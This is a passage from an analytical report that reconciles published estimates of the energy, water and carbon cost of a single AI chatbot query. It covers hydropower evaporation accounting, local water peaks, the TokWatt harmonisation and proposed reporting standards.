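Elsworth and colleagues multiply the energy that reaches the computing equipment by Google's water usage effectiveness (WUE). They exclude overhead energy because WUE is measured per kilowatt-hour of computing. One litre per kilowatt-hour is the same as one millilitre per watt-hour, so:

*(0.24 − 0.02) Wh × 1.15 mL per Wh ≈ 0.25 mL*

Google's published 0.26 mL is consistent with this, since it presumably used unrounded energy values.

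Off-site water depends on all the electricity the data centre buys, including overhead. With the Lawrence Berkeley factor, it comes to:

*0.24 Wh × 4.52 mL per Wh ≈ 1.08 mL*

The total is then about 1.34 mL, five times the published figure. This is approximate, because the factor is an American average for 2023 and Google has data centres in many countries. It also assumes that every data centre uses its local grid's mix, regardless of power contracts or on-site generators. The laboratory's later update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), covers electricity but has no new water factor.

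Google's fleet average also doesn't show differences between sites and companies. Han and colleagues calculated that the 2024 WUE of five large American operators ranged from 0.10 to 1.36 litres per kilowatt-hour. At those rates, the same 0.22 Wh of computing would consume between 0.02 and 0.30 mL of water on site.

### Half a litre for 10 to 50 answers

Li and colleagues included off-site water from the start. They began with a statement by GPT-3's developers that generating 100 pages of text takes about 0.4 kWh, or 4 Wh per page. They assumed the same server energy for a request with up to 800 words of input and 150 to 300 words of output, and calculated:

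*water per answer = server energy × (WUE + PUE × off-site factor)*

For Microsoft's average American data centre, this gives 4 × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.142), or 16.9 mL. Half a litre is then enough for about 30 answers. Repeating the calculation for other locations produced the well-known range:

| Location | On-site | Off-site | Total per answer | Answers per 500 mL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 0.1 mL | 7.0 mL | 7.1 mL | 70 |
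| Texas | 1.0 mL | 6.6 mL | 7.6 mL | 66 |
| US average | 2.2 mL | 14.7 mL | 16.9 mL | 30 |
| Arizona | 6.5 mL | 23.4 mL | 29.9 mL | 17 |
| Washington State | 3.8 mL | 43.7 mL | 47.5 mL | 11 |

The model and the energy per answer are the same in every row, so location accounts for the whole sevenfold difference. The "10 to 50" range is slightly narrow, since the figures for Ireland and Texas are above 65 answers. Arizona has the highest on-site water consumption of these locations, while Washington's total is high because of reservoirs behind hydropower dams.

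The 4 Wh figure is the weakest input for applying the result today. Li and colleagues called it conservative and cited tests in which a smaller model, Llama-3-70B, used about 10 Wh per request. But Oviedo and colleagues estimated only 0.09 Wh for the similar Llama 3.1 70B on a busy server. If server energy is 0.3 Wh instead of 4 Wh, the total falls from 16.9 to 1.3 mL with the same American factors.

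### A bottle of water per email

In September 2024, the *Washington Post* published a much higher estimate, for GPT-4. Verma and Tan's *A Bottle of Water Per Email* credited the calculation to Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, who also worked on the GPT-3 estimate. Crouse (2024) reports the figures as 519 mL of water and 0.14 kWh of electricity for a 100-word email in *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle*.

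Dividing the water by the electricity gives 3.7 mL per watt-hour, close to the American average in the GPT-3 study, so the water factors had hardly changed. Nearly all of the thirtyfold increase came from raising the energy per answer from 4 to 140 Wh. The article's methodology note refers readers to the earlier study, which has no energy estimate for GPT-4.

Ren later told Sentient, for *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use*, that the energy input was a mid-2024 figure from EcoLogits, an organisation that estimates the footprint of AI services. Andy Masley, an independent researcher who has criticized many claims about AI and water, suggests instead in *I might have found the specific way* that Ren took about 5 Wh for an email from Llama-3-70B and multiplied it by 26, because GPT-4 reportedly had 26 times as many parameters. That scaling would be a mistake if, as reported, GPT-4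 used only about 280 billion of its 1.8 trillion parameters for each token. Masley inferred this calculation from a podcast interview, so Ren's own account is better evidence.

Masley checks the 140 Wh figure without relying on the reconstruction. A server drawing 10 kW would have to spend 50 seconds on a single email to use that much energy, with no other requests sharing it. Commercial servers handle many requests at once, so the figure is far too high for a normal chatbot. Masley estimates that it is 50 to 250 times too high, but gets that range by multiplying several suspected errors that partly overlap.

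Ren now says the 519 mL estimate "should not be used to describe general AI/ChatGPT or today's optimized systems". EcoLogits' current figure for an email is about 6 mL, according to Sentient. Ren attributes the reduction to new methods and data, and considers it broadly consistent with Google's reported efficiency gains. The drop therefore can't show how much more efficient the models became.

By the proportions in the GPT-3 study, only about 70 mL of the 519 mL bottle would have evaporated in the data centre, though many people also assumed that all of it did.

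### Mistral's 45 mL and Altman's 0.3 mL

Mistral AI's figure of 45 mL for a 400-token answer comes from a life-cycle assessment that includes making the servers. Manufacturing is probably only a small part of the 45 mL, because Mistral AI attributes about 91% of the water consumption over Mistral Large 2's life cycle to training and inference. Chip factories still need very pure water to rinse silicon, as well as water for cooling, and Li and colleagues cite Apple's report that its supply chain accounts for 99% of its water footprint.

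If cooling and power generation accounted for 91% of the 45 mL and used water at the rates applied above for Google, generating the answer would take about 7 Wh, far more than most estimates for a short answer from a large model. Inefficient serving or a grid that uses more water could explain the difference.

Altman gave no method for his figure of 0.000085 gallons, or 0.32 mL, and WIRED (2025) points out that he didn't define an average query or say whether the figure included training. But he also gave an energy figure of 0.34 Wh, which implies 0.95 mL per watt-hour. That is close to Google's rate for cooling alone and much lower than the American average for power generation, so the figure probably covers only on-site water. If so, adding off-site water at 4.52 mL per watt-hour would raise it to about 1.9 mL.

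| Estimate | Energy | On-site water | Off-site water | Hardware manufacture | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 mL | excluded | excluded | 0.26 mL |
| Altman | 0.34 Wh | probably 0.32 mL | probably excluded | unknown | 0.32 mL |
| Li and colleagues, US average | 4 Wh (servers only) | 2.2 mL | 14.7 mL | excluded | 16.9 mL |
| Mistral AI | unpublished | included | included | included | 45 mL |

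### The dispute over Google's comparison

Elsworth and colleagues describe Google's 0.26 mL as "orders of magnitude less than previous estimates" of 45 to 50 mL. The 45 mL is Mistral's life-cycle figure, and the 50 mL is the top of Li and colleagues' range, which includes off-site water. Ren told The Verge that the comparison was misleading because Li and colleagues had counted both direct and indirect water.

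Ren is right about this. Compared with the American average in that study, Google's figure is 65 times lower, and the gap has three parts:

*17.7 (energy) × 0.48 (cooling) × 7.7 (off-site water) ≈ 65*

The 4 Wh assumed for GPT-3 is almost 18 times Google's computing energy per prompt. That alone would give a large difference in water use, even though Google's data centres consume about twice as much cooling water per kilowatt-hour as Microsoft's average. The factor of 7.7 arises only because one total includes water used by power plants and the other doesn't. Comparing only on-site water, 2.2 mL for GPT-3 against 0.26 mL for Google, reduces the gap to about 8.5 times.

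Differences in what the companies count may also explain much of the gap between Google's and Mistral's water figures, though they explain little of the gap in emissions. Adding off-site water to Google's figure cuts the ratio of Mistral's figure to Google's from about 170 to 34. Removing manufacturing from Mistral's figure would probably lower the ratio only slightly further.

Google told The Verge that it was open to submitting the paper for peer review, but declined to answer a list of other questions on the record. According to TechRadar's *Google reveals just how much energy each Gemini query uses*, the company maintains that its figures represent the average user's experience, but it did not address off-site water in either response.

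Jonathan Koomey, a co-author of the Lawrence Berkeley report, offers a better defence. He told WIRED that off-site water probably shouldn't count towards a data centre's footprint, because people rarely count it for other industries. This is a good reason not to compare a data centre's full footprint with a factory's on-site water use. But Google's paper includes the power plants' greenhouse gas emissions, so leaving out the same plants' water is inconsistent. Publishing the on-site and off-site amounts separately would satisfy both Koomey and Ren.

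### Evaporation from hydropower reservoirs

Much of the off-site water in these estimates evaporates from reservoirs behind dams. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) identifies two choices that determine how much of this evaporation to assign to electricity. The analyst can count all of it (gross) or subtract what the land and river lost before the dam existed (net), and can then assign the result entirely to electricity or divide it among all the reservoir's uses.

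Suppose a reservoir loses 1 billion litres a year to evaporation, the same area lost 600 million before the dam was built, and the dam generates 50 million kWh a year. Gross evaporation is 20 litres per kilowatt-hour and net evaporation is 8. If the reservoir also provides irrigation, flood control and recreation, splitting the net figure equally among the four uses assigns 2 litres to each kilowatt-hour. For real American hydropower, the two extremes in one dataset are 84 and 4.32 litres per kilowatt-hour.

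Bakken, Killingtveit and colleagues (2013), in *Water consumption from hydropower plants*, found that most studies divided gross reservoir evaporation by annual electricity output, and judged this method too simple. It in effect assumes that no water evaporated from the site before the dam was built.

*The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) counts 8 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour of hydropower. Setting that figure to zero lowers its estimate of off-site water for 472 large data centres by 43%, from 226 to 128 billion litres a year. The table below applies the study's averages and the two national factors above to Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt.

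| Off-site factor | Litres per kWh | Off-site water | Total with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley | 4.52 | 1.08 mL | 1.34 mL |
| Li and colleagues | 3.14 | 0.75 mL | 1.01 mL |
| *Hidden Water Geography*, with reservoirs | 1.95 | 0.47 mL | 0.73 mL |
| *Hidden Water Geography*, without reservoirs | 1.10 | 0.26 mL | 0.52 mL |

For the same prompt, off-site water is therefore between one and four times the on-site amount. The effect is larger in places that rely on hydropower. Masley calculates that excluding reservoir evaporation would lower the GPT-3 figure for Washington from 47.5 to about 5.5 mL.

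Masley argues for excluding reservoir evaporation because the same water would evaporate whether or not a data centre used the electricity. This consequential argument is sound for a single query, or even a single data centre connected to an existing dam. An attributional assessment still has to assign the evaporation to someone, and the people who use the dam's electricity could reasonably be assigned a share. Assigning all of the gross evaporation to them is hard to justify under either approach.

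Withdrawal figures are even more sensitive to hydropower. Some datasets count all the water that passes through a dam's turbines as withdrawn, even though it continues downstream. Li and colleagues note that counting it raises the American average from about 44 to 386 litres per kilowatt-hour. Off-site withdrawal for a Gemini prompt would then be 93 mL instead of 11 mL.

### Is the water in one query negligible?

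Masley argues in *The AI water issue is fake* that AI uses very little water compared with ordinary activities. Willison (2025) quotes Masley's calculation that all American data centres used 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023, about 0.2% of national consumption. Lawrence Berkeley estimates about 48 million gallons a day for cooling alone and 620 million with off-site water included, or 0.04% and 0.5% of Masley's national total. All of these shares are small, and AI was only part of what those data centres did.

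Masley puts the average American's water footprint at 422 gallons, or about 1,600 litres, a day. A hundred Gemini prompts at 1.34 mL each would add 0.13 litres, less than 0.01% of that. Heavy use of coding agents would add more: at the same rate of water use per kWh, the 3 kWh a day that Hausfather estimated for his own use would add about 17 litres, or 1%.

Comparisons with food depend on whether rain is counted. WIRED gives more than 400 gallons for one burger, which presumably includes rain that fell on pasture and crops. Sentient excludes rain and gives 925 litres per kilogram of beef, or about 105 litres for a quarter-pound patty. Most of AI's water comes from rivers, lakes and aquifers, so the figure without rain is the fairer comparison. Even by that lower figure, a patty takes as much water as 78,000 Gemini prompts.

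Masley's numbers are good evidence that skipping chatbot questions saves little water. But they measure shares of national or personal water use, and residents who oppose a data centre usually worry about one aquifer or water utility. Masley acknowledges that individual data centres can strain local systems. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told WIRED that data-centre water isn't a nationwide crisis in the near term but will be "a big problem" in places already short of water.

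A data centre's water use can look very different at local and national scales. Karen Hao wrote in *Empire of AI* that a proposed Google data centre near Santiago, Chile, could need over a thousand times as much water as the local population. Masley found that this figure was about a thousand times too high because of a confusion over units. By the corrected figure, the data centre would still have needed roughly as much water as all the residents of a town, in a country with a long-running drought.

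### Weighing a litre by local scarcity

LCA practitioners account for such differences by multiplying each litre consumed by a scarcity factor. The usual method, AWARE, assigns a higher factor to areas where less water remains after people and ecosystems have met their needs. *GreenDirector* (2026) calls it the consensus method and notes that the European Commission has adopted it for product footprints. In the American version, a factor above 1 means above-average stress, according to *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026).

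A hypothetical company can answer the same prompt from a data center in a wet basin that uses cooling towers, or from one in a dry basin that mostly uses dry coolers.

| | Wet basin | Dry basin |
|---|---|---|
| On-site water consumed | 0.26 mL | 0.05 mL |
| Scarcity factor | 0.5 | 20 |
| Scarcity-weighted water | 0.13 | 1.0 |

The dry site consumes a fifth as much water as the wet site but has almost eight times the weighted footprint. If it used cooling towers too, its weighted footprint would be 5.2, or 40 times that of the wet site.

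Actual data centres show a similar pattern. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* cites an estimate that the American West and Southwest have about 20% of the country's servers but around 70% of the industry's scarcity-weighted footprint. Wu, Hua and Ding (2025), in *Not All Water Consumption Is Equal*, apply scarcity weights to language-model serving and find that choosing where and when to run it can reduce its impact.

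Off-site water needs its own scarcity weights, because the power plants may be in different basins from the data centre. The non-profit Ceres analysed seven states that host around half of American data centres and found that 66% of the electricity generated there uses water from areas with at least medium-high water stress, Facilities Dive reports.

A scarcity-weighted millilitre isn't a physical volume, so it isn't comparable with Google's 0.26 mL. Analysts should also report the unweighted amount. Weighting the water used in hardware manufacture is harder, because the analyst often doesn't know which factory made a chip or when.

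Elsworth and colleagues say Google's new data centres in places with high water stress will use air cooling during normal operations, and they expect WUE at these sites to approach zero as older equipment retires. If that happens, a fleet average of 1.15 will overstate on-site water consumption where it matters most. However, "normal operations" may not include the hottest days, so these sites may still use water for cooling then.

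### Why the hottest day matters to a town

Even monthly scarcity factors can miss a local shortage, because a river may have plenty of water while the town's treatment plant and pipes are at their limit. Utilities have to build for the day of highest demand. Data centres that evaporate water only in hot weather have modest annual totals, but they use most of that water when demand from other customers is also highest.

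The peaking factor is water use on the busiest day divided by use on an average day. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives 1.5 to 2.5 for typical users of public water, while Han and colleagues find that data centres often reach 6 and sometimes exceed 10. The request for one Microsoft facility in Wisconsin was up to 700,000 gallons a day, against an expected average of 23,000, a factor of about 30. The measured peak could be lower than the request, but the utility still has to reserve the capacity.

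Suppose two data centres each withdraw 100 million gallons of water a year. One withdraws about 0.27 million gallons every day, and the other withdraws 2 million gallons a day on only the 50 hottest days. If they do the same amount of computing and evaporate the same share of the water, they have the same WUE and water use per query. A town with 1 million gallons of spare daily capacity could supply the first but not the second.

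Many towns have less spare water than an AI data centre can need. Han and colleagues estimate that evaporative cooling for 100 megawatts of computing, a modest load for a new AI site, generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day. In a 2006 federal survey, the latest available, American water systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had an average surplus of 0.84 million gallons a day. A representative of the water authority in Newton County, Georgia, said "we just don't have the water" when a data centre requested 6 million gallons a day.

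Nationally, Han and colleagues project that data centres will account for only 0.6% to 1.1% of annual withdrawals from American public water systems in 2030. But supplying them on peak days would require 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity, compared with the roughly 1,000 million that New York City uses on an average day. If data centres cut their water use per kilowatt-hour by 10% a year, they would need 227 to 604 million instead. Operators rarely disclose their peaks, so these projections rely on ratios of peak to average use from a limited number of public records.

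Data centres also consume about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with about 12% for other users of public systems, so they return a much smaller share to the river for towns downstream.

If a town can't supply enough water to meet a data centre's peak demand, the operator can install dry coolers, but these use more electricity. One company says that evaporative cooling at its planned Louisiana sites will cut electricity demand by 25% to 35% during the summer peak, when the grid has the least power to spare.

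## Reconciling conflicting figures: a worked comparison

Two figures for the same kind of AI request can differ for several reasons at once, and some of those reasons push in opposite directions. Finding one difference between two studies therefore doesn't explain the gap between their results. It is more reliable to divide one figure by the other and account for the ratio step by step:

1. Match the unit of work. Note what each figure is for, how long the answer is, and whether the figure is a mean or a median. If one figure is for a chat answer and the other for an agent task, stop there, because no factor converts between them.
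2. List what each boundary contains, from the chip to the training run.
3. Check each figure's method and date. A figure can describe a machine that someone metered or one that someone imagined, and a year can change the result many times over.
4. Scale only where a known factor exists. PUE and emission factors qualify because companies publish them. For an unknown, such as the length of a typical answer, use a low and a high value.
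5. State what is left:

*unexplained remainder = ratio of the two figures ÷ product of the known factors*

A remainder of 1 means the factors account for the whole gap. If it is below 1, the factors multiply to more than the gap, so one of them is too large or another difference between the estimates has the opposite effect.

### How TokWatt harmonises the published estimates

Bahi applied much of this procedure to a whole literature in the TokWatt database, released in October 2026. It contains 134 estimates from 13 sources, covering 57 AI models or systems. Only 22 of the estimates are direct measurements, while 98 are modelled. Each row has a boundary flag for each of five layers, from accelerators to hardware manufacture, showing whether the source counted the layer, approximated it, counted part of it, left it out or didn't say.

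Bahi then converts the energy values to a common boundary of servers plus facility overhead, which excludes idle capacity and manufacture because so few sources cover them:

- If an estimate counts accelerators but not the host, Bahi multiplies it by 1.72, the ratio of Google's full figure to its accelerator energy. This applies to 3 estimates.
- If it counts the host but not cooling and power conversion, Bahi multiplies it by 1.13, the median of four PUE values. This applies to 19 estimates.
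- The other 110 stay as published, including those with no stated boundary.

The factor of 1.72 is slightly too high for this purpose because Google's full figure includes idle machines, which Bahi's common boundary excludes. Without them, the factor would be about 1.57. The error of about 10% affects three rows.

For each task, Bahi selects the comparable estimates and takes their median as a reference value. The range runs from the lowest to the highest value reported as plausible in any selected source.

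| Task | Reference value | Range | Estimates selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh | 7, from 5 sources |
| One image | 1.2 Wh | 0.63–13 Wh | 3, from 2 sources |
| Chat over a long document | 2.9 Wh | 2.5–6.0 Wh | 3, from 2 sources |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh | 10, from 2 sources |
| One short video | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 Wh | 3, from 2 sources |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh | 1 |

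Twelve of the 19 reference values rest on a single source. The value for reasoning is only slightly better supported, because nine of the ten rows behind it come from Jegham and colleagues, who supplied 91 of the database's rows in total. If their assumption of small batches is wrong, the reference value for reasoning is wrong too.

### Why the estimates for a short answer converge

After harmonisation, TokWatt's 33 estimates for a short chat answer range from 0.032 Wh, for an open model with eight billion parameters, to 3.3 Wh, which is de Vries's 2.9 Wh multiplied by 1.13. The five estimates for the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a generic large commercial service, lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh.

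| Estimate | Energy | Length of answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 Wh | undisclosed | meters in Google's data centres |
| Epoch AI | 0.30 Wh | 500 tokens | number of operations, assumed utilisation |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 Wh | median of 300 tokens | Nvidia's benchmarks of open models |
| Altman | 0.34 Wh | undisclosed | none given |
| Jegham and colleagues | 0.42 Wh | 300 tokens | response times, assumed batch size |

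Bahi rescaled only four of the 33 estimates, and none of these five. Selection alone therefore reduces the spread from a factor of 100 to a factor of 1.8. Selecting is reasonable, because a small open model and a commercial chatbot use different amounts of energy, but the result depends on which estimates are selected. Bahi's own rule also admits Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and adding them widens the spread to a factor of 4.

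The five estimates also don't describe answers of the same length. If energy is proportional to output, Epoch AI's estimate falls to 0.18 Wh for 300 tokens. The three estimates with a stated length then differ by a factor of 2.3 instead of 1.4, so some of their apparent agreement was coincidence.

Google's two figures for the same prompts provide a test of the scaling against a known answer. Multiplying the narrow figure of 0.10 Wh by 1.72 gives 0.17 Wh, but Elsworth and colleagues measured 0.24 Wh. The remaining factor of 1.4 reflects efficient sites, which boundary scaling can't correct for. For the same reason, a benchmark that runs one request at a time will still overstate energy use after harmonisation.

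The reference value of 0.34 Wh, the median of the seven selected estimates, is Altman's figure, the only one with no stated method or boundary. Bahi reports that the reference value stays the same when the scaling factors change, and explains that it rests on an estimate already at the common boundary. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which boundary Altman's figure uses. Leaving it out would raise the median only to about 0.37 Wh.

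### Whether the agreeing estimates are independent

Agreement between five estimates is strong evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. The data scientist Hannah Ritchie (2025), in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini*, questions whether Altman's estimate confirms Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh, because Altman may have wanted a number to publish and relied on Epoch AI's.

Epoch AI published first, so Altman's energy figure may have come from its estimate. But Altman also gave a figure for water, which Epoch AI didn't estimate, so at least part of his statement had another origin. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomed the energy figure as "a real number" but pointed out how much was missing. Until OpenAI explains where the number came from, it adds very little to the other four.

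The three modelled estimates all start from Nvidia servers of the H100 generation with a maximum power of 10.2 kW, and two assume that a busy server draws about 70% of its maximum. If OpenAI's machines were very different, all three estimates would probably be wrong in the same direction. They also rely on guesses about the size of GPT-4o or of models like it. They use different evidence for the most important input, which is how fast the machines work. However, Jegham and colleagues' figure depends on the batch size they chose, and other plausible sizes would have given anything from 0.24 to 0.76 Wh.

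Oviedo and colleagues cite the other four estimates as support because all four fall within their interquartile range of 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. But the top of that range is almost four times the bottom, so an estimate can easily fall within it. Researchers who already know the published figures may also check a result more carefully when it differs from them. There is no sign that this happened here. The preprint's median was 0.34 Wh, the same as Altman's figure, and the revision lowered it to 0.31 Wh.

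Google's estimate is the most independent of the five, because it comes from meters on Google's own fleet.

Shared errors matter because averaging doesn't remove them. Suppose each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 2. The average of five independent estimates would be wrong by a factor of about 1.4, and the average of two by about 1.6. If all five shared the same error, the average would still be wrong by a factor of 2. In practice, the estimates are probably equivalent to two or three independent ones.

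That is enough to conclude that an ordinary text answer from a large chatbot in 2025 took a few tenths of a watt-hour rather than several watt-hours. It isn't enough to choose between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, and it doesn't apply to long reasoning or agents. Ritchie more cautiously accepts anything from 0.3 to 3 Wh for a typical query, partly because top-down estimates are often higher than bottom-up ones. The upper end looks too high for a short answer, but the concern is reasonable because bottom-up models could agree with one another and still share a bias.

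### De Vries's 2.9 Wh and Google's 0.24 Wh

These two figures differ by a factor of 12. De Vries's figure is based on the SemiAnalysis estimate in Patel and Ahmad's *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption* (2023). They assumed 13 million daily users, each receiving 15 answers of 2,000 tokens, and invited readers to challenge their assumptions. The result is a mean for very long answers, whereas Google's figure is a kind of median for answers of undisclosed length.

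The boundaries of the two estimates differ less than they appear to. De Vries's figure already includes idle capacity, because Patel and Ahmad assumed that the servers sit idle half the time. It leaves out only cooling and power conversion. Adding these at Google's PUE of 1.09 raises the figure from 2.9 Wh to about 3.2 Wh and the ratio between the estimates from 12 to 13, so matching the boundaries widens the gap.

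De Vries also assumed that servers draw maximum power around the clock, even though they were supposed to be idle half the time. If they draw 70% of their maximum throughout, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1.4. If they draw 70% only when busy, and 30% of that busy level when idle, the factor is 2.2.

| Status | Factor | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified | Cooling and power conversion, missing from de Vries | widens it from 12 to 13 |
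| Bounded | Maximum power instead of actual power | explains a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 |
| Bounded | 2,000-token answers, if Gemini's have 250 to 500 | explains a factor of 4 to 8 |
| Undisclosed | ChatGPT's real servers and requests in early 2023 | could work either way |
| Undisclosed | Gemini's models, batching and answer lengths | probably explains part of the gap |
| Undisclosed | Gemini's mean energy per prompt | would narrow the gap |

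The two bounded factors together explain a 6- to 18-fold difference, which leaves a remaining factor of 0.7 to 2.3. Because that range includes 1, they could account for the entire gap.

That leaves surprisingly little room for two years of better chips and models. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 in Google's 33-fold reduction in a single year to better models, and a factor of 1.4 to fuller use of the machines. Patel and Ahmad may have been too optimistic about other inputs, since they assumed that OpenAI used its chips twice as efficiently as FasterTransformer, Nvidia's serving software at the time. Alternatively, Gemini's typical answer may be longer than 500 tokens once any hidden reasoning is counted, but outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

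Most of the gap between the two figures could come from an assumption about 1,500-word answers, so the comparison doesn't support the common reading that a query now takes a tenth of the energy it took in 2023. Ritchie suggests that 3 Wh was reasonable until recently, because Google's median prompt used about 9 Wh a year before (33 times 0.24 Wh is closer to 8). But that was a different company's service, so the similarity of the two numbers doesn't show that de Vries's inputs were right.

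### Mistral's 1.14 grams and Google's 0.03 grams

Mistral AI's estimate for a 400-token answer is 1.14 grams of CO2e, about 35 times Google's estimate of 0.033 grams for its median prompt, although the two estimates have similar boundaries. Ritchie suspects that Mistral AI's figure also includes training, but this is unlikely because the company reports training separately. The confusion may come from the company's chart, which Willison criticizes for combining training and inference into a single share of 85.5% of emissions.

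The most important accounting difference is the emission factor. Mistral AI uses location-based factors, and Google uses market-based ones. With a location-based factor, Google's estimate rises to 0.093 grams of CO2e per prompt, and the ratio of Mistral's estimate to Google's falls from 35 to 12.

Mistral AI doesn't publish the emission factor of its own electricity, but says the computing often takes place in regions with carbon-intensive power. A plausible lower bound is therefore Google's location-based average of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, and an upper bound is a coal plant's 907 grams.

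According to Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI*, electricity for training and inference is the main source of the model's emissions. If electricity's 85.5% share also holds for a single answer, it accounts for about 0.97 of the 1.14 grams emitted. Dividing 0.97 grams by the two emission factors gives 1.1 to 2.8 Wh per answer, or 4.5 to 12 times Google's 0.24 Wh.

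| Status | Factor | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified | Google's clean-energy purchases | explains a factor of 2.8 |
| Quantified, if the 85.5% share applies | Hardware manufacture | explains almost nothing |
| Bounded | Carbon intensity of Mistral AI's electricity | explains a factor of 1 to 2.6 |
| Bounded | Date of Mistral AI's data | could explain nothing or the whole gap |
| Undisclosed | Energy per answer and load on Mistral AI's servers | could explain most of the remainder |
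| Undisclosed | Size of Google's model and length of its answers | could explain most of the remainder |

The remaining gap is a factor of 4.5 to 12 before adjusting for the date, which could make a large difference. Google's emissions per prompt fell by a factor of 44 in the year to May 2025, so its median prompt in May 2024 caused about 1.4 grams, or over 3 grams with location-based factors. Mistral AI's figure for one answer would have been lower than both, but Mistral AI doesn't state the period it covers.

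Model size could also explain some of the gap. Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion parameters, according to *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions*, and Mistral AI finds that impacts are roughly proportional to model size. If Google's model were a tenth as large, the difference in size alone would explain a roughly tenfold difference in impacts.

However, a 123-billion-parameter model shouldn't need 1.1 to 2.8 Wh for 400 tokens. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a 300-token answer takes 0.09 Wh from a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.39 Wh from a 405-billion-parameter one. Scaling either estimate to Mistral AI's model size and answer length gives about 0.2 Wh on a busy server. Underused servers are therefore a likelier explanation than model size alone, because a server handling one request at a time can use 3 to 18 times as much energy per token as a fully loaded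 one.

Mistral AI's water figure makes the energy harder to estimate. At the rates of water use applied earlier to Google, 45 mL implies about 7 Wh per answer. But if 7 Wh caused only 0.97 grams of emissions, the electricity's emission factor would be about 140 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is too low to call carbon-intensive. Either the data centres and their power plants use far more water than those rates suggest, or much of the computing runs on cleaner power than Mistral AI's description implies.

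### Real differences, accounting choices and ignorance

Published figures differ for three reasons. First, systems and tasks use different amounts of energy, so some differences would remain even if every company measured in the same way. Second, accounting choices vary, which changes the figure even for the same machines doing the same work. Third, analysts have to guess facts that companies know, such as the length of a typical answer, and their guesses differ.

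| Comparison | Ratio | Accounting choices | Real differences | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's full and narrow figures | 2.4 | 1.72 from the boundary, 1.4 from the choice of sites | none | none |
| Mistral AI and Google | 35 | 2.8 | up to 12, from grids, models, server load and date | how the 12 divides among them |
| De Vries and Google | 12 | widen the gap to 13 | unknown | 6 to 18, from guesses about answer length and power |

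Answer length can belong in different columns, depending on whether it is known or guessed. If two companies publish the lengths of their answers and one company's answers are twice as long, the extra energy is a real difference. De Vries's 2,000 tokens were a guess by SemiAnalysis, so the energy they add belongs under ignorance, even though it is calculated the same way.

Each source of spread needs different treatment. Readers can remove accounting differences by converting figures to the same basis, as with Google's emission factor. They should keep real differences, because the average of a small model and a large one describes neither. Where information is missing, they should use a wider range, but published ranges rarely cover all of the uncertainty. For example, the interquartile range of 0.16 to 0.60 Wh from Oviedo and colleagues doesn't account for the possibility that the model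 behind ChatGPT is much larger or smaller than the three open models they simulated.

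## What a comparable report must disclose

Much of the disagreement between published figures comes from facts that providers know but haven't disclosed, such as the length of a typical answer. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* counts more than a dozen working groups that claim to be developing standards for reporting AI emissions, but finds no standard in wide use. Four proposals are detailed enough to compare.

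### Who wrote the proposals

Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) is a method from the Green Software Foundation, an industry group, for scoring the emissions of any software. It became an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031, in March 2024 through a procedure for adopting specifications that other bodies have already written. According to *Information technology — Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification* (2024), the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, prepared the text.

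In December 2025 the Green Software Foundation ratified SCI for AI, an extension of its SCI method. ISO has approved only the original method. The foundation planned to submit the extension to ISO in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*.

The Green Software Foundation's *How do you measure AI's carbon footprint?* reports that more than 20 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and IBM, took part in the workshops behind SCI for AI. Google and Microsoft are also steering members of the foundation. AI providers therefore helped write the rules for scoring their own products. Their interests didn't determine every rule, since SCI gives no credit for the clean-energy purchases that make Google's published emissions so low.

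*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* has eight authors, six of them from Watershed, which sells carbon accounting to companies. Watershed gains if its customers have to count one more source of emissions. Llopis-Garcia, of SOMA AI in Barcelona, wrote the four-tier method alone and released its data and calculator openly.

AFNOR, the French standards body, published AFNOR SPEC 2314, *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*, in 2024. More than a hundred people from companies, research institutes and public agencies drafted it in six months, at the request of the French environment ministry. The document says it should not be presented as a French standard, because only the group that wrote it has approved it.

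| | SCI for AI | *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* | Llopis-Garcia | AFNOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | varies: token, image, agent workflow | million tokens | million tokens | one year of service to all users |
| Boundary | separate scores for development and use | data centre, hardware, training | data centre, hardware, buildings, final training runs | user devices, networks, data centres, all training |
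| Allocation | hardware by time and share reserved | by tokens | by weighted tokens | hardware mostly by time, reused models by number of requests |
| Emission factor | location-based or marginal | location-based and market-based | grid of the serving region | location-based preferred |
| Water | none | on-site, optional | on-site and off-site | on-site and off-site |
| Outside check | not required | optional | not required | must say whether there was one |

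### How much freedom each unit leaves

The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* defines the score as:

*SCI = (energy × carbon intensity of the grid + embodied emissions) ÷ number of functional units*

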